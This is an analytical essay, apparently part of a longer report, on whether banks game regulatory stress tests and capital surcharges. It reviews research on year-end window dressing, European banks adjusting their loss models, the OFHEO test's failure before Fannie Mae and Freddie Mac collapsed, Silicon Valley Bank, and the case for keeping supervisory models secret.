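The evidence is much clearer for another capital requirement. Eight US banks must hold extra capital, called a surcharge, because their failure would do the most damage to the financial system. In early 2020 the surcharges ranged from 1.0% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets. The Fed calculates each one with a published formula, mostly from the bank's figures on 31 December, so the bank knows which of its figures count and when.

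One input is the notional amount of a bank's over-the-counter derivatives, which is the total face value of contracts agreed directly with other parties rather than on an exchange. A bank can cut this figure quickly through "compression", which means cancelling contracts that offset each other. Suppose it receives a fixed interest rate on a $10 billion contract and pays the same rate on a $9 billion contract with otherwise identical terms. The total face value is $19 billion. If the bank can replace both with a single $1 billion contract, the total falls by about 95% while its exposure to interest rates stays the same.

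*How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020) compares eight such banks with 20 other large banks between late 2013 and September 2019. In the fourth quarter, the face value of the eight banks' derivatives fell by 13.4% relative to the others. None of the 12 other indicators changed significantly.

Banks might always have reduced their derivatives before the new year, so Berry and colleagues also used data on interest-rate contracts going back to 1996. After the surcharge took effect in 2016, the fourth-quarter drop at the eight banks was larger than in earlier years, by about 10% for swaps and 24% for forwards. It did not change significantly for options.

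*How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2021), a longer version of the study, makes other explanations harder to believe. Many new rules affected derivatives in these years, but only the surcharge gave banks a reason to cut them every fourth quarter. Indicators that regulators average over a quarter or a year did not drop at year-end. Nor did indicators that help determine whether a bank belongs to the group but not how large its surcharge is. The drop in derivatives was bigger for contracts that go through clearing houses. These contracts are more standardized and so easier to compress. Studies of European banks have also found year-end reductions, though partly in other indicators.

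According to the Risk.net column *G-Sib regime*, the indicators that the eight banks cut at year-end rise sharply again in January, so the cuts are window dressing. Compression might make a failed bank easier to wind up, since it would have fewer contracts, but that benefit would have to last beyond the new year.

All eight of these banks also take the stress test, so some of the banks with the most at stake in it have already adjusted their balance sheets to a known formula and date. They may not be able to do the same for the whole test, because loans are much harder to move than trading positions. The Fed's reform proposal of October 2025 would let it choose the date of the global market shock from a full year, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), which would make temporary changes harder to time. The proposal would also cut the number of separate price moves in the shock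 from over 20,000 to about 2,300. With fewer price moves, the test would treat more positions that differ in risk as identical, and a bank could choose the riskier ones without having to hold more capital.

### How to tell gaming from a real fall in risk

The surcharge study can detect window dressing because the change reverses after year-end. If a bank's balance sheet looks safer on 31 December than in November or February, and the difference is larger than at similar banks without the same incentive, window dressing is the likely reason. Investigators need the comparison banks because some changes are seasonal, such as the rise in credit card balances before Christmas. But this method would miss a bank that renewed its macro hedges every quarter, or one that had moved permanently into assets whose risk the models understate.

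Market prices are more useful for judging lasting changes. If a bank has become safer, its shares should become less volatile and insurance against its default should become cheaper, relative to similar banks. If its projected losses fall by a quarter but neither measure changes, the improvement may exist only in the test. This evidence is seldom conclusive, because investors may have expected the change or may believe that the government would rescue the bank anyway.

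Supervisors have a more direct check, because they hold the detailed data and can rerun the test with a slightly different scenario. For example, they could spread the fall in share prices over a year instead of applying it at once. Equity capital would help a bank about as much as before. A three-month hedge would lose most of its value, unless the supervisors assumed that the bank could renew it at the old price.

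Researchers can also look at which assets banks add. Growth in assets with low projected losses proves little by itself, because the test is supposed to encourage it. Banks' response to a change in the Fed's models is more revealing, because the projected loss on a type of loan can fall overnight while the borrowers stay the same. Tarullo says the Fed now phases in significant changes so that banks have time to adjust their portfolios, which gives researchers a known period to study. If tested banks then buy more of the loans whose projected losses fell than untested banks do, they are responding to the model. The interest rates on those loans would help to show whether the banks are also gaming it. Lenders generally charge riskier borrowers more, so a bank that keeps choosing the loans with the highest interest rates among those with the same projected loss rate is probably taking risks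 that the model doesn't measure.

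## Have banks adjusted their own models to suit the test?

Some European banks have probably adjusted their models to suit the test, although the leading estimate of the size of the adjustment depends heavily on statistical choices. In the United States, where the Fed's models determine the result, banks seem to have copied those models less than critics feared.

In the European test, a bank can improve its result by changing its own model as well as by changing its loans. The European Banking Authority (EBA) makes banks hold their balance sheets constant over the three-year projection, but it can less easily prescribe how their borrowers would behave in a deep recession. Such recessions are rare, so several models may fit the past about equally well and still give quite different losses in the scenario. A bank can then pick the model that gives the lowest losses.

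The reward for adjusting models is less direct in Europe than in the United States. The 2016 European test had no pass mark, and supervisors used the result as one of several inputs when they set each bank's capital requirement.

### Three reasons for a change in losses

A bank's projected losses depend on how much it has lent, how severe the scenario is and how its model translates the scenario into defaults. In *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018; journal version 2024), the Federal Reserve economists Niepmann and Stebunovs separated these influences for the European tests of 2014 and 2016 by changing one at a time.

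Suppose a bank has €200 billion of loans in the 2014 test and €180 billion in the 2016 test. Unemployment rises by four points in the 2014 scenario and by five in the 2016 scenario. The bank's 2014 model projects a loss rate of 1%, plus 0.5 points for each point of extra unemployment. Its 2016 model adds only 0.4 points.

| Loans | Scenario | Model | Loss rate | Losses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
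| 2014 | 2014 | 2014 | 3.0% | €6.0 billion | |
| 2016 | 2014 | 2014 | 3.0% | €5.4 billion | −€0.6 billion (loans) |
| 2016 | 2016 | 2014 | 3.5% | €6.3 billion | +€0.9 billion (scenario) |
| 2016 | 2016 | 2016 | 3.0% | €5.4 billion | −€0.9 billion (model) |

The new model removed exactly the €0.9 billion that the harsher scenario should have added to the bank's losses. The bank reports only the first and last of these results, which look unremarkable because its loans and losses both fell by 10%.

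The new model may still be right. If the bank had since moved to safer borrowers, its losses should respond less to unemployment. It would be more suspicious if, across many banks, the models became most lenient where the new scenario was harshest, because a hypothetical scenario contains no evidence about how risky a bank's borrowers are.

### The 2014 and 2016 tests

Outsiders can't see the banks' models, so Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated them. The EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, type of loan, year and scenario. For corporate and retail loans separately, and for each test separately, they fitted this equation to the projections of 50 banks:

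log(loss rate ÷ (1 − loss rate)) = α + β × F

F combines GDP growth, unemployment and inflation in the country where the bank made the loans. β is the bank's sensitivity to those conditions, and α sets the general level of its losses. The logarithm keeps every predicted loss rate between 0% and 100%.

With an estimated model for each year, they could work out the losses for any combination of loans, scenario and model. In the adverse scenario, the totals for all the banks were:

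| Loans | Scenario | Model | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2014 | 2014 | €254 billion |
| 2016 | 2014 | 2014 | €237 billion |
| 2016 | 2016 | 2014 | €237 billion |
| 2016 | 2016 | 2016 | €179 billion |

In this sequence, the change in loans reduced losses by €17 billion, the new scenario made almost no difference to the total, and the new models removed €58 billion. With the old models, losses in the 2016 test would have been 33% higher. (A shorter summary, Niepmann and Stebunovs's *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018), puts the figure at around 28%.)

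The new models project losses of €387 billion on the 2014 loans and scenario, far more than the €254 billion from the models banks used at the time, so the new models weren't simply more lenient. Each year's models project lower losses on their own test than the other year's models do, as one would expect if banks had tailored them to that test.

The main finding is that the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario had the largest reductions from model changes. The regression coefficient was −1.43, so if the new scenario would have raised one bank's losses by 10% more than another's, the first bank's model change typically lowered its losses by about 13% more. Niepmann and Stebunovs controlled for changes in loan riskiness, using the ratio of risk-weighted to total exposures.

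After a similar allowance, model changes reduced the average bank's losses by an amount equivalent to 1.7% of its CET1 capital. At the ten banks that benefited most, the average reduction was equivalent to 15% of CET1 capital, which would be €6 billion for a bank with €40 billion of such capital.

Investors seem to have noticed the model changes. In the two days after the 2016 results came out, a bank's shares returned about 0.2 percentage points more for every 10% by which the changes had reduced its stress-test losses. Insurance against default also became more expensive for these banks, especially those with little spare capital, although this result is statistically weak. If investors had thought the loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that investors expected lower capital requirements.

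### Objections to the estimate

In *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, Kok sympathised with the finding but doubted that it supported strong conclusions. Kok worked on stress test models at the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area.

Kok repeated the analysis on 85 euro-area banks and found the same pattern, with a smaller coefficient of −0.64. The published projections include changes that supervisors have asked for, so Kok also tested the banks' first submissions, which should be closer to their own models. The coefficient was negative in all four versions of this test, but statistically significant in only two. For the model changes between 2016 and 2018, it was negative in both versions and significant in one. By then, a new accounting standard had changed how banks record expected losses, which complicates the comparison.

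Kok's more serious objection concerns α. Default rates change gradually, so a bank whose borrowers are already defaulting less when the test starts will project lower losses throughout. The estimated equation can only reflect this through a lower α, which then counts as a change of model even if the bank has not changed its model. Kok therefore measured model changes through β only. With the same three economic variables, the coefficient was −0.47 and barely significant. With five other sets of variables, it was negative twice and positive three times, and only two of these five results, both positive, were significant. This version could miss some gaming, however, because a bank can also lower its projected losses by lowering α.

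Kok also pointed out that the estimates of the models are not independent of the scenarios. Suppose the invented bank never changed its model, which gives a loss rate of 3.0% in both scenarios, but researchers wrongly estimate that the model would give 3.5% in the second. They would get the same table as before, with the scenario apparently adding €0.9 billion and a new model apparently removing it. Errors like this would produce the pattern that Niepmann and Stebunovs found, with a coefficient of about −1. Their estimate of −1.43 is not statistically distinguishable from −1.

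Some of their other results are harder to explain by estimation error. Within each bank, the offsetting model changes were stronger for countries where the bank had more of its loans, which is where a lower loss rate would help it most. The offset was also somewhat stronger where the new scenario would have raised losses than where it would have lowered them.

There is better evidence that banks skew their models in their own favor when they calculate ordinary capital requirements. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2016 study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig of German banks that began using their own models to set risk weights. The models predicted fewer defaults than occurred, and the loans made under the new system had lower risk weights but higher losses. The study used actual losses, so there was no need to infer a hidden model from a bank's projections.

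Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon (2017), whose method Niepmann and Stebunovs adapted, took a more favourable view of the European test in *Back-testing European stress tests*. They estimated the banks' models from the 2014 projections, entered how each country's economy then performed, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. For the European Union as a whole, the predictions were informative and unbiased at both large and small banks. But the predicted losses tended to be too low for banks from countries with weaker banking systems and too high for those from countries with stronger ones.

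Both studies can be right, because models that were accurate on average in 2014 could still have become more lenient at particular banks before the next test. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that accuracy hardly changed overall. The 2014 models accounted for 48% of the variation in banks' actual loss rates from 2013 to 2016, and the 2016 models for 50%. Models tended to improve at banks with little spare capital, which supervisors may have watched more closely, and to get worse at stronger banks. Neither study could check the projections against a recession as deep as the one in the scenario.

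Some banks probably adjusted their models to suit the new scenario. The pattern fits their incentives and the German evidence, and it appears in some of the first submissions. But in Kok's results the estimate can change sign depending on which economic variables are used, so neither the 28% nor the 33% figure is reliable.

### How supervisors check the banks' models

The ECB's main defence is a process called quality assurance. *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked in 2016. Banks first submitted their projections in April. The ECB compared them with the output of its own top-down models and with the projections of similar banks, and flagged any large differences. A bank then had to change its figures or justify them with evidence. There were three cycles, and in the last one a bank that had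 not convinced the ECB had to accept the supervisors' view. The final results came out at the end of July.

These checks limit how far a bank can understate its projections, but they are less likely to catch a small understatement. A bank that has been through several rounds may also learn roughly how large a difference the ECB will tolerate.

To test whether the scrutiny affected banks' later behaviour, Kok and colleagues compared 63 tested banks with 69 untested ones in 2015 and 2017. The tested banks' average risk weight on their credit exposures fell by 4.2 percentage points relative to the untested banks. The fall was larger at banks that had more issues to discuss with supervisors, or that discussed them for longer. These banks had not been riskier to begin with. The researchers found no such effect from higher capital requirements or from publication of a bank's detailed results.

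The two groups of banks were very different in size, with average assets of €287 billion and €8.8 billion, but the result held in comparisons between banks of more similar size. A bigger difficulty is that many large banks calculate risk weights with their own models, so a lower average weight might reflect a more lenient model rather than safer loans. Kok and colleagues found similar results with other measures of risk, including estimates of the likelihood of default from the rating firm Moody's, which makes that explanation less likely. Kok and one co-author, Pancaro, worked at the ECB, so they were evaluating their own institution. A later fall in credit risk also doesn't establish that banks had become more honest in their projections.

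European supervisors have also taken some projections away from the banks. In 2020 the EBA consulted on adding a separate "supervisory leg" to the test (Llorent-Jurado and Ordaz-Sanz, 2024). The 2025 round made a more limited change, moving forecasts of net interest income from the banks to a platform run by supervisors, according to PwC's *EBA publishes draft stress test methodology and templates for 2025*. FIS's *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks*, a paper from a financial software company, adds that ECB staff, for the first time, checked banks' work on site while the test was running.

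For 2027, the EBA plans a test that is still mainly bottom-up but includes top-down projections of net interest income and net fee and commission income. Its draft method, *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), has an annex on how to project the fees. These changes should make it harder for banks to overstate their projected income. But the EBA does not list credit losses among the top-down projections. Credit losses are the largest source of losses in the adverse scenario, and they are the part of the test that Niepmann and Stebunovs studied.

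### Have US banks copied the Fed's models?

The Dodd-Frank Act required US banks to run their own tests alongside the Fed's, and the Fed considered both sets of results when it assessed their capital plans. A bank with much more optimistic results than the Fed's could expect questions, so it had a reason to imitate the Fed.

Hirtle, Kovner and McKay (2014), in *Becoming More Alike?*, compared the Fed's projections for 18 large banks with the banks' own. In the 2014 test the Fed projected a combined loss of $188 billion, and the banks about $130 billion. The gap was smaller than in 2013, mainly because the banks had become more pessimistic. *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (2015), a follow-up on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the gap shrank again in 2015, to about $40 billion. (A BHC is a bank holding company.) But the gap in projected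 loan losses widened by $20 billion in 2014, and in 2015 it was about as large as in 2013.

Loss rates give a better comparison than dollar losses, because from 2014 the Fed made its own assumptions about how much banks would lend during the recession. Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues calculated average loss rates for the same 18 banks:

| Type of loan | Fed, 2013 | Fed, 2015 | Banks, 2013 | Banks, 2015 |
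|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loans | 7.5% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| First mortgages | 6.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Credit cards | 16.7% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Commercial and industrial | 6.9% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Commercial property | 8.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

For all loans together, the gap between the Fed's loss rate and the banks' narrowed from 2.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues think this suggests that the banks were adapting their models to the Fed's, but their figures don't support that very well. The banks' loss rates fell for every type of loan in the table, and the gap narrowed only where the Fed's fell further. For commercial property, the Fed's rate rose while the banks' fell. The general decline in loss rates probably had more to do with the loans, which had become safer since the crisis, as Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues also say.

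Averages could still hide imitation by individual banks. In the most direct test, *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed's Stress Test Results?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015), Deng, Hirtle and Kovner asked whether a bank's projection was closer to its own projection from the year before or to the Fed's. For loan losses, revenue and net income, only the bank's own past projection was a significant predictor.

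They then checked whether banks had moved to close the gap. When the Fed had projected higher loan losses than a bank did, the bank lowered its own projection the following year almost half the time, although a bank trying to match the Fed would have raised it. Banks' revenue projections did move somewhat towards the Fed's, but this explained little of the overall change. The study covers only the changes into 2014 and 2015. Niepmann and Stebunovs mention a later study by Covas (2017), which also found lasting disagreement between the banks' projections and the Fed's.

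### Monoculture without copying

There is thus little evidence up to 2017 that US banks had adopted the Fed's view of loan losses. The incentive to do so has grown since, because the stress capital buffer of 2020 made it more valuable to predict the Fed's result. Fuller disclosure would also make the Fed's models easier to copy.

Banks can share the Fed's blind spots without copying its models, though. Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues argue that if the Fed's projection determines how much capital the largest banks hold, they all depend on the Fed's models, whatever their own models show. Suppose the Fed's model understates the risk of office loans and a bank's own model doesn't. If the bank holds extra capital against those loans, it earns a lower return on equity than competitors that hold only what the Fed requires. The bank's own model will make the banking system safer only if its managers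 are willing to accept that lower return.

Banks' portfolios have converged more clearly than their models have. Gandhi and Purnanandam found that the tested banks' lowest projected capital ratios had become less spread out, and estimated that the banks' possible losses were more alike in 2016–18 than in 2013–15. Bräuning and Fillat, economists at the Boston Fed, found that banks with poor results shifted their portfolios towards those of banks with good results. Kirimhan, Nazlioglu and Payne (2024), in *Are stress-tested banks in the United States becoming similar?*, found convergence in profitability, asset quality and sources of income. Similar portfolios remain a danger even if the banks' models are independent.

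In Europe, the checks against gaming may make banks' models more alike. Quality assurance compares each bank with its peers and with the ECB's models, so a bank has to defend an unusual projection even when it is unusual because the bank knows its borrowers better. Kok raised the possibility that this would make banks' models more similar, then their portfolios, and that banks would then take more risk. In the early results, however, risk fell at the tested banks. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that the accuracy of banks' models became more similar between 2014 and 2016, because the models that had most understated losses became stricter. That was an improvement, but the same pressure would do harm if it led a bank to drop a correct model that was stricter than the ECB's.

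## What dangers have familiar tests missed?

Familiar stress tests have missed a fall in house prices and a rise in interest rates. In September 2008 the US government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had reported enough capital in every round of a test whose equations were public. An outdated model and a mild scenario explain that failure better than gaming does. In March 2023 losses on bonds caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail. The bank had never taken the Fed's test, but the test would probably have missed the problem.

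### A stress test written into a regulation

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders. They keep some and turn the rest into securities, and for a fee they cover investors' losses if borrowers default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages.

A 1992 law created a regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) explains how much of the test the law itself fixed. Each company needed enough capital to survive ten bad years, plus 30% for management and operational failures. Ten-year Treasury yields would rise by up to six percentage points in one scenario and fall by up to six in the other, and the worse result set the requirement. For mortgage losses, OFHEO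 had to find the worst regional experience on record. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and took its house prices from the same part of the country.

The law also required OFHEO to describe the test so fully that anyone with the data could run it. "The model can't be a black box," its acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999. OFHEO therefore printed every equation and coefficient in the government's official journal. Congress had wanted the rule by the end of 1994, according to a statement at a House hearing. OFHEO finished it in September 2001 and began to enforce it a year later.

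For each quarter, the mortgage model gave the probability that a loan would default:

P(default) = exp(Xβ) ÷ [1 + exp(Xβ) + exp(Xγ)]

X contains features of the loan, including its age, its size relative to the value of the house when the lender issued the loan, and the chance that the house is now worth less than the borrower owes. The coefficients β and γ measure how strongly each feature affects default and early repayment. OFHEO estimated them from loans made between 1979 and 1997. It never re-estimated them or added a variable, although lenders had since begun to rely on credit scores and to make loans with little proof of income.

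### What the companies did with the model

OFHEO (2002) reported with the first results that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both had copies of the test and had built it into their business. They responded mainly by hedging against changes in interest rates. In the three years after OFHEO proposed the rule in 1999, the face value of Fannie Mae's derivatives rose by 172% and Freddie Mac's by 248%. OFHEO noted that fairly cheap hedges could greatly reduce the capital a company needed. Freddie Mac needed only $5.7 billion in capital and held $21.4 billion.

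These hedges seem to have reduced real risk, unlike the macro hedges that some banks later bought. James Lockhart, who ran OFHEO from 2006, criticised the companies severely, but he also told the commission investigating the financial crisis that they had managed their interest-rate risk reasonably well (*Testimony of James B. Lockhart*, 2010). Mortgage defaults did far more damage. The companies lost $232 billion of capital between 2008 and 2010, of which Frame and colleagues attribute $181 billion to guarantees on home loans.

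Frame and colleagues argue that full disclosure allowed the companies to take risks that the model captured badly, and gave them less reason to invest in their own risk management. They don't test this claim, and some of their evidence suggests that gaming was not the main problem. The companies also had to meet a simpler minimum, based on size rather than risk. When this minimum was higher than the stress-test requirement, as it usually was, the companies gained nothing by lowering the stress-test requirement. Freddie Mac's stress-test requirement stayed below 2% of assets from 2003 to 2007, while its minimum was between 3.0% and 4.5%.

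The companies' new loans don't show a large shift into risks outside the model either. Borrowers' credit scores fell slightly. Loans with little documentation rose from almost none to about 10% of new loans in 2003, but lenders may simply have started reporting them. Lockhart blamed the looser standards on the government's targets for lending to lower-income households and on the companies' pursuit of market share and short-term profit.

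### Passing until the end

The companies' reported capital stayed well above the stress-test requirement to the end. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from OFHEO's first results, OFHEO (2008) and FHFA (2008). The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) replaced OFHEO in July 2008.

| Date | Fannie Mae: required | Fannie Mae: held | Freddie Mac: required | Freddie Mac: held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
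| 31 March 2002 | 20.2 | 26.3 | 5.7 | 21.4 |
| 31 March 2008 | 23.1 | 47.7 | 26.1 | 42.2 |
| 30 June 2008 | 36.3 | 55.6 | 20.1 | 42.9 |

Freddie Mac's capital requirement fell by $6 billion in its last full quarter as an independent company, while the housing market was collapsing. On 22 August 2008, FHFA notified Freddie Mac that it proposed to classify the company as adequately capitalized (Dickerson, 2008). About two weeks later, the government took over both Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. FHFA then used its discretion to label them undercapitalized as of June, even though both had met every formal requirement then. The Treasury eventually put in $187.5 billion.

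The definition of capital also made the companies look stronger than they were, because it left out some losses they had not yet recorded in their profits, including $5 billion on Freddie Mac's old hedges. Lockhart says Freddie Mac's capital was already negative with its assets and debts valued at market prices.

### What an updated model would have shown

Frame and colleagues reran the test on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They used a large commercial database because they lacked the companies' own records. Their coefficients for the late 1990s were close to the ones OFHEO had published, so the substitute data seem adequate.

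They began by giving OFHEO's model the actual house prices and interest rates, so any error had to come from the model and not the scenario. At the end of 2007 the model predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years. The actual figure was about 2.0%, and a year later it was 2.5%.

Re-estimating the coefficients every quarter, on the latest seven years of data, roughly halved the errors after 2006. The effect of a small down payment had changed the most. In data from before 2000, a borrower who had put down less than 10% was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down at least 40%, and by the end of 2008 such a borrower was 16 times as likely.

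Frame and colleagues then added credit scores, documentation, local unemployment and county house prices. The forecasts improved again, mostly because of the two local variables. Credit scores and documentation made little difference to the total, although leaving them out is the more obvious flaw in a mortgage model.

Under OFHEO's own scenario, the estimated capital needed for these loans by the time of the takeover was 0.51% of their value in the original model, 1.7% in the re-estimated model and 3.7% in the version with extra variables. On roughly $3.9 trillion of loans, those percentages come to about $20 billion, $66 billion and $144 billion.

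The timing of the warning helps separate the model's faults from the scenario's. The law required the companies to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed. The table shows when each version of the test would first have required more than that.

| Model | OFHEO's house prices | Actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
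| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Early 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

Changing only the house prices, or re-estimating only the coefficients, would have brought the warning forward by three quarters. Making both changes and adding the extra variables would have given OFHEO two years' notice.

Even the best version of the test would have given no warning before 2006, because it counted only loans the companies already had. More than half of their loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. In 2002, Congress's audit office had advised OFHEO not to add future loans, saying that any assumptions about them would be speculative. The Fed's test, by contrast, assumes that banks keep lending.

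An earlier warning might not have saved the companies. They would have had to raise a lot of capital quickly, charge more or shrink, and Frame and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting squeeze on mortgage lending could have made the crisis worse.

### Publication, slow rule-making or a mild scenario?

Barr warns that public comment will make the Fed's models ossify, and he cites Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent. Their case supports part of his argument, but the failure has three possible causes, and secrecy would have addressed only some of them.

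The scenario was too mild, and it would have been just as mild if OFHEO had kept it secret. House prices fell by 11% from their peak in the test and by almost 18% in reality, the worst national fall on record. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to foresee that, but they criticise it for assuming that prices would rise by 2% over the first ten quarters, since borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. Suppose a family borrows $180,000 to buy a $200,000 house. In OFHEO's scenario, the house is worth $204,000 after two and a half years, so a family that loses its income can sell it and repay the loan. If the price has instead dropped by 18%, to $164,000, the sale won't cover the loan.

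Publication exposed this weakness early. At a 1999 hearing described in American Banker's *Plan Called Too Soft on Freddie and Fannie*, the Republican congressman Richard Baker pointed out that the rating firm Moody's assumed a 27% fall in house prices. Kinsey replied that OFHEO's scenario was sufficient for the time being and that lawmakers were partly responsible for its limits. OFHEO went ahead with a scenario in which house prices fell 11%.

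Slow rule-making is a more likely reason for the outdated coefficients. Because they were part of a regulation, OFHEO had to propose any change, take comments, consult other agencies and publish the rule again. But it could change the rule when it wanted to. OFHEO amended the rule in March 2002 and December 2006, and in December 2007 it proposed another change, which it adopted after a 90-day comment period. New coefficients would have taken more work, but OFHEO had six years to produce them.

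Politics probably discouraged it as well. Congress controlled OFHEO's budget, and the companies had powerful friends there. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, Congress made the agency's 2005 funding conditional on replacing its director. Lockhart quotes an email in which a Fannie Mae executive recalled that the company used to "be able to write, or have written rules that worked for us". The comment process gave the companies another way to press for easier terms. Fannie Mae's *Proposed OFHEO Risk-Based-Capital Regulations*, for example, objected that OFHEO's scenario raised short-term interest rates by more than Congress had specified for ten-year rates. The study by Frame and colleagues can't show how much of the delay was due to procedure and how much to fear of the companies.

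There is only weak evidence that publishing the model did harm by helping the companies game the test. The test seldom determined how much capital they needed, and they used their knowledge of it mainly to hedge a real risk. A supervisor can publish a model and still re-estimate it every year, as long as each update doesn't require a new regulation. The case is therefore a stronger argument against making models hard to change than against letting banks see them.

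### The bank failures of March 2023

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac prepared for changes in interest rates but failed because of bad loans. In 2023 the danger came from interest rates, after the Fed had spent more than a decade testing banks mainly for bad loans.

When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. Suppose the invented bank from earlier has $100 billion of its Treasuries in ten-year bonds that pay 1.5% a year. If market yields rise to 4%, the bonds are worth about $80 billion. The bank will get its money back if it can wait ten years. If depositors want their money sooner, it may have to sell the bonds and take the $20 billion loss.

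The loss is unrealised until the bank sells, and the rules determine whether it reduces regulatory capital. In late 2019 the Fed introduced a waiver that let all but nine of the largest banks exclude such gains and losses from that capital, according to the Risk.net column *The AOCI elephant in the DFAST room* (2023). (AOCI, or accumulated other comprehensive income, is the accounting item that includes them, and DFAST is the Dodd-Frank Act stress test.) Ignoring tax, the invented bank's CET1 ratio drops from 12% to 10% if it has to count the loss and stays at 12% if it has the waiver. Even the nine banks don't have to count losses on bonds they have said they will hold to maturity.

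The Fed began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022. A year later Silicon Valley Bank announced a large loss on bonds it had sold, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed on 10 March 2023. Signature Bank failed two days later. Neither had taken the Fed's supervisory test. Silicon Valley Bank had grown past the $100 billion threshold too recently, and Signature had no holding company for the Fed to test.

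The Fed ran its 2023 test after the failures, using a scenario it had already published, and the test would still have missed the problem. The main scenario was a recession in which the long-term Treasury yield fell to 1.25%. At that yield, the invented bank's bonds are worth about $102 billion, so its $20 billion loss becomes a small gain. The Fed had added a second scenario with high interest rates, but used it only to estimate trading and counterparty losses at the eight largest banks.

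Correcting only the scenario or only the waiver would not have been enough. If the Fed had assumed rising rates but kept the waiver, the test would have shown the higher cost of deposits but not the fall in bond prices. If it had dropped the waiver but still assumed falling rates, the bonds would have gained value. The Fed also couldn't count the losses only in the test, because its regulations require it to use the capital rules that apply to banks at the time.

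### Did banks take the risk because the test left it out?

These facts show that the test left out an important risk, but not that banks took the risk because the test left it out. Silicon Valley Bank had never faced the test when it built up its bonds, so a desire to score well can hardly have been its main motive. It might have been preparing for its first test, but it had a simpler reason to buy bonds, which was to invest the deposits that had poured in during 2020 and 2021.

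The waiver is a more plausible influence on what banks bought than the scenario. It affected the capital ratio that a bank reported every quarter, whether or not the bank took the test, and it made long-term bonds look safer than they were. Researchers could look for its effect by comparing the nine banks that had to count unrealised losses with slightly smaller ones that didn't. If the waiver mattered, the smaller banks should have bought more long-term bonds after 2019 than their new deposits would explain. Comparing tested and untested banks that all had the waiver would show whether the Fed's scenarios had a separate effect.

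The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did include a steep rise in interest rates, and the two companies bought far more protection against changes in rates once they knew that it would. They had other reasons to hedge, including the growth of their mortgage portfolios. But their response offers some indirect evidence that a rising-rate scenario would have given large banks a reason to hedge their bonds before 2022, provided that the losses counted against their capital.

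## When does theory say a supervisor should keep its model secret?

Banks whose capital depends on a stress test have more reason to exploit a published model than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. In economic theory, secrecy is better than full disclosure if the supervisor can set the pass mark freely and banks are fairly alike. Some disclosure is better if banks differ widely, if failing costs them little, or if the pass mark is fixed and banks are so afraid of failing that they turn down good loans.

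### Two kinds of loan

Suppose a bank has $100 billion to lend and can make two types of loan. In a severe recession type A loses 4% and type B loses 8%, but the supervisor's model projects 5% for both. The two types have the same average return over good and bad years, so if one year in ten brings a severe recession, type B must earn about 0.44 percentage points more than type A in the other nine. Shareholders prefer type B because they keep the extra income in good years and cannot lose more than their investment in a bad one.

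The bank has enough capital to pass the test if projected losses are no more than $5 billion. If it knows the model, it can put everything into type B. If it doesn't, it has to allow for the model having the right figures, in which case $100 billion of type B would show losses of $8 billion. To be sure of passing either way, it can hold no more than $25 billion of type B.

| | Type A | Type B | Projected loss | True loss | Hidden shortfall |
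|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank knows the model | $0 | $100 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion | $3 billion |
| Bank is unsure of the model | $75 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $0 |

The model's 5% is correct for a bank with three-quarters of its loans in type A, and a supervisor might well arrive at that figure from past data that did not distinguish the two types. If the bank then moves $75 billion from type A to type B, each billion adds $40 million to its true losses and nothing to its projected losses, which creates a shortfall of $3 billion.

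Secrecy prevents the shortfall only because the bank thinks the model may be better than it is. If the bank worked out from past results that the model treats the two types alike, it would behave as if the supervisor had published the model. Secrecy can also make the bank too cautious. If the bank feared that the model put type A at 7%, it could safely lend only about $71 billion, even if it made no type B loans.

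### The bank's choice under secrecy

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, study this trade-off formally in a setting with one bank and one supervisor. Their working paper of the same name (Leitner and Williams, 2020) describes the setting in detail. The bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one, and it knows ω, what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The supervisor has only s, its model's estimate of ω. This estimate tends to be higher for better assets but contains errors.

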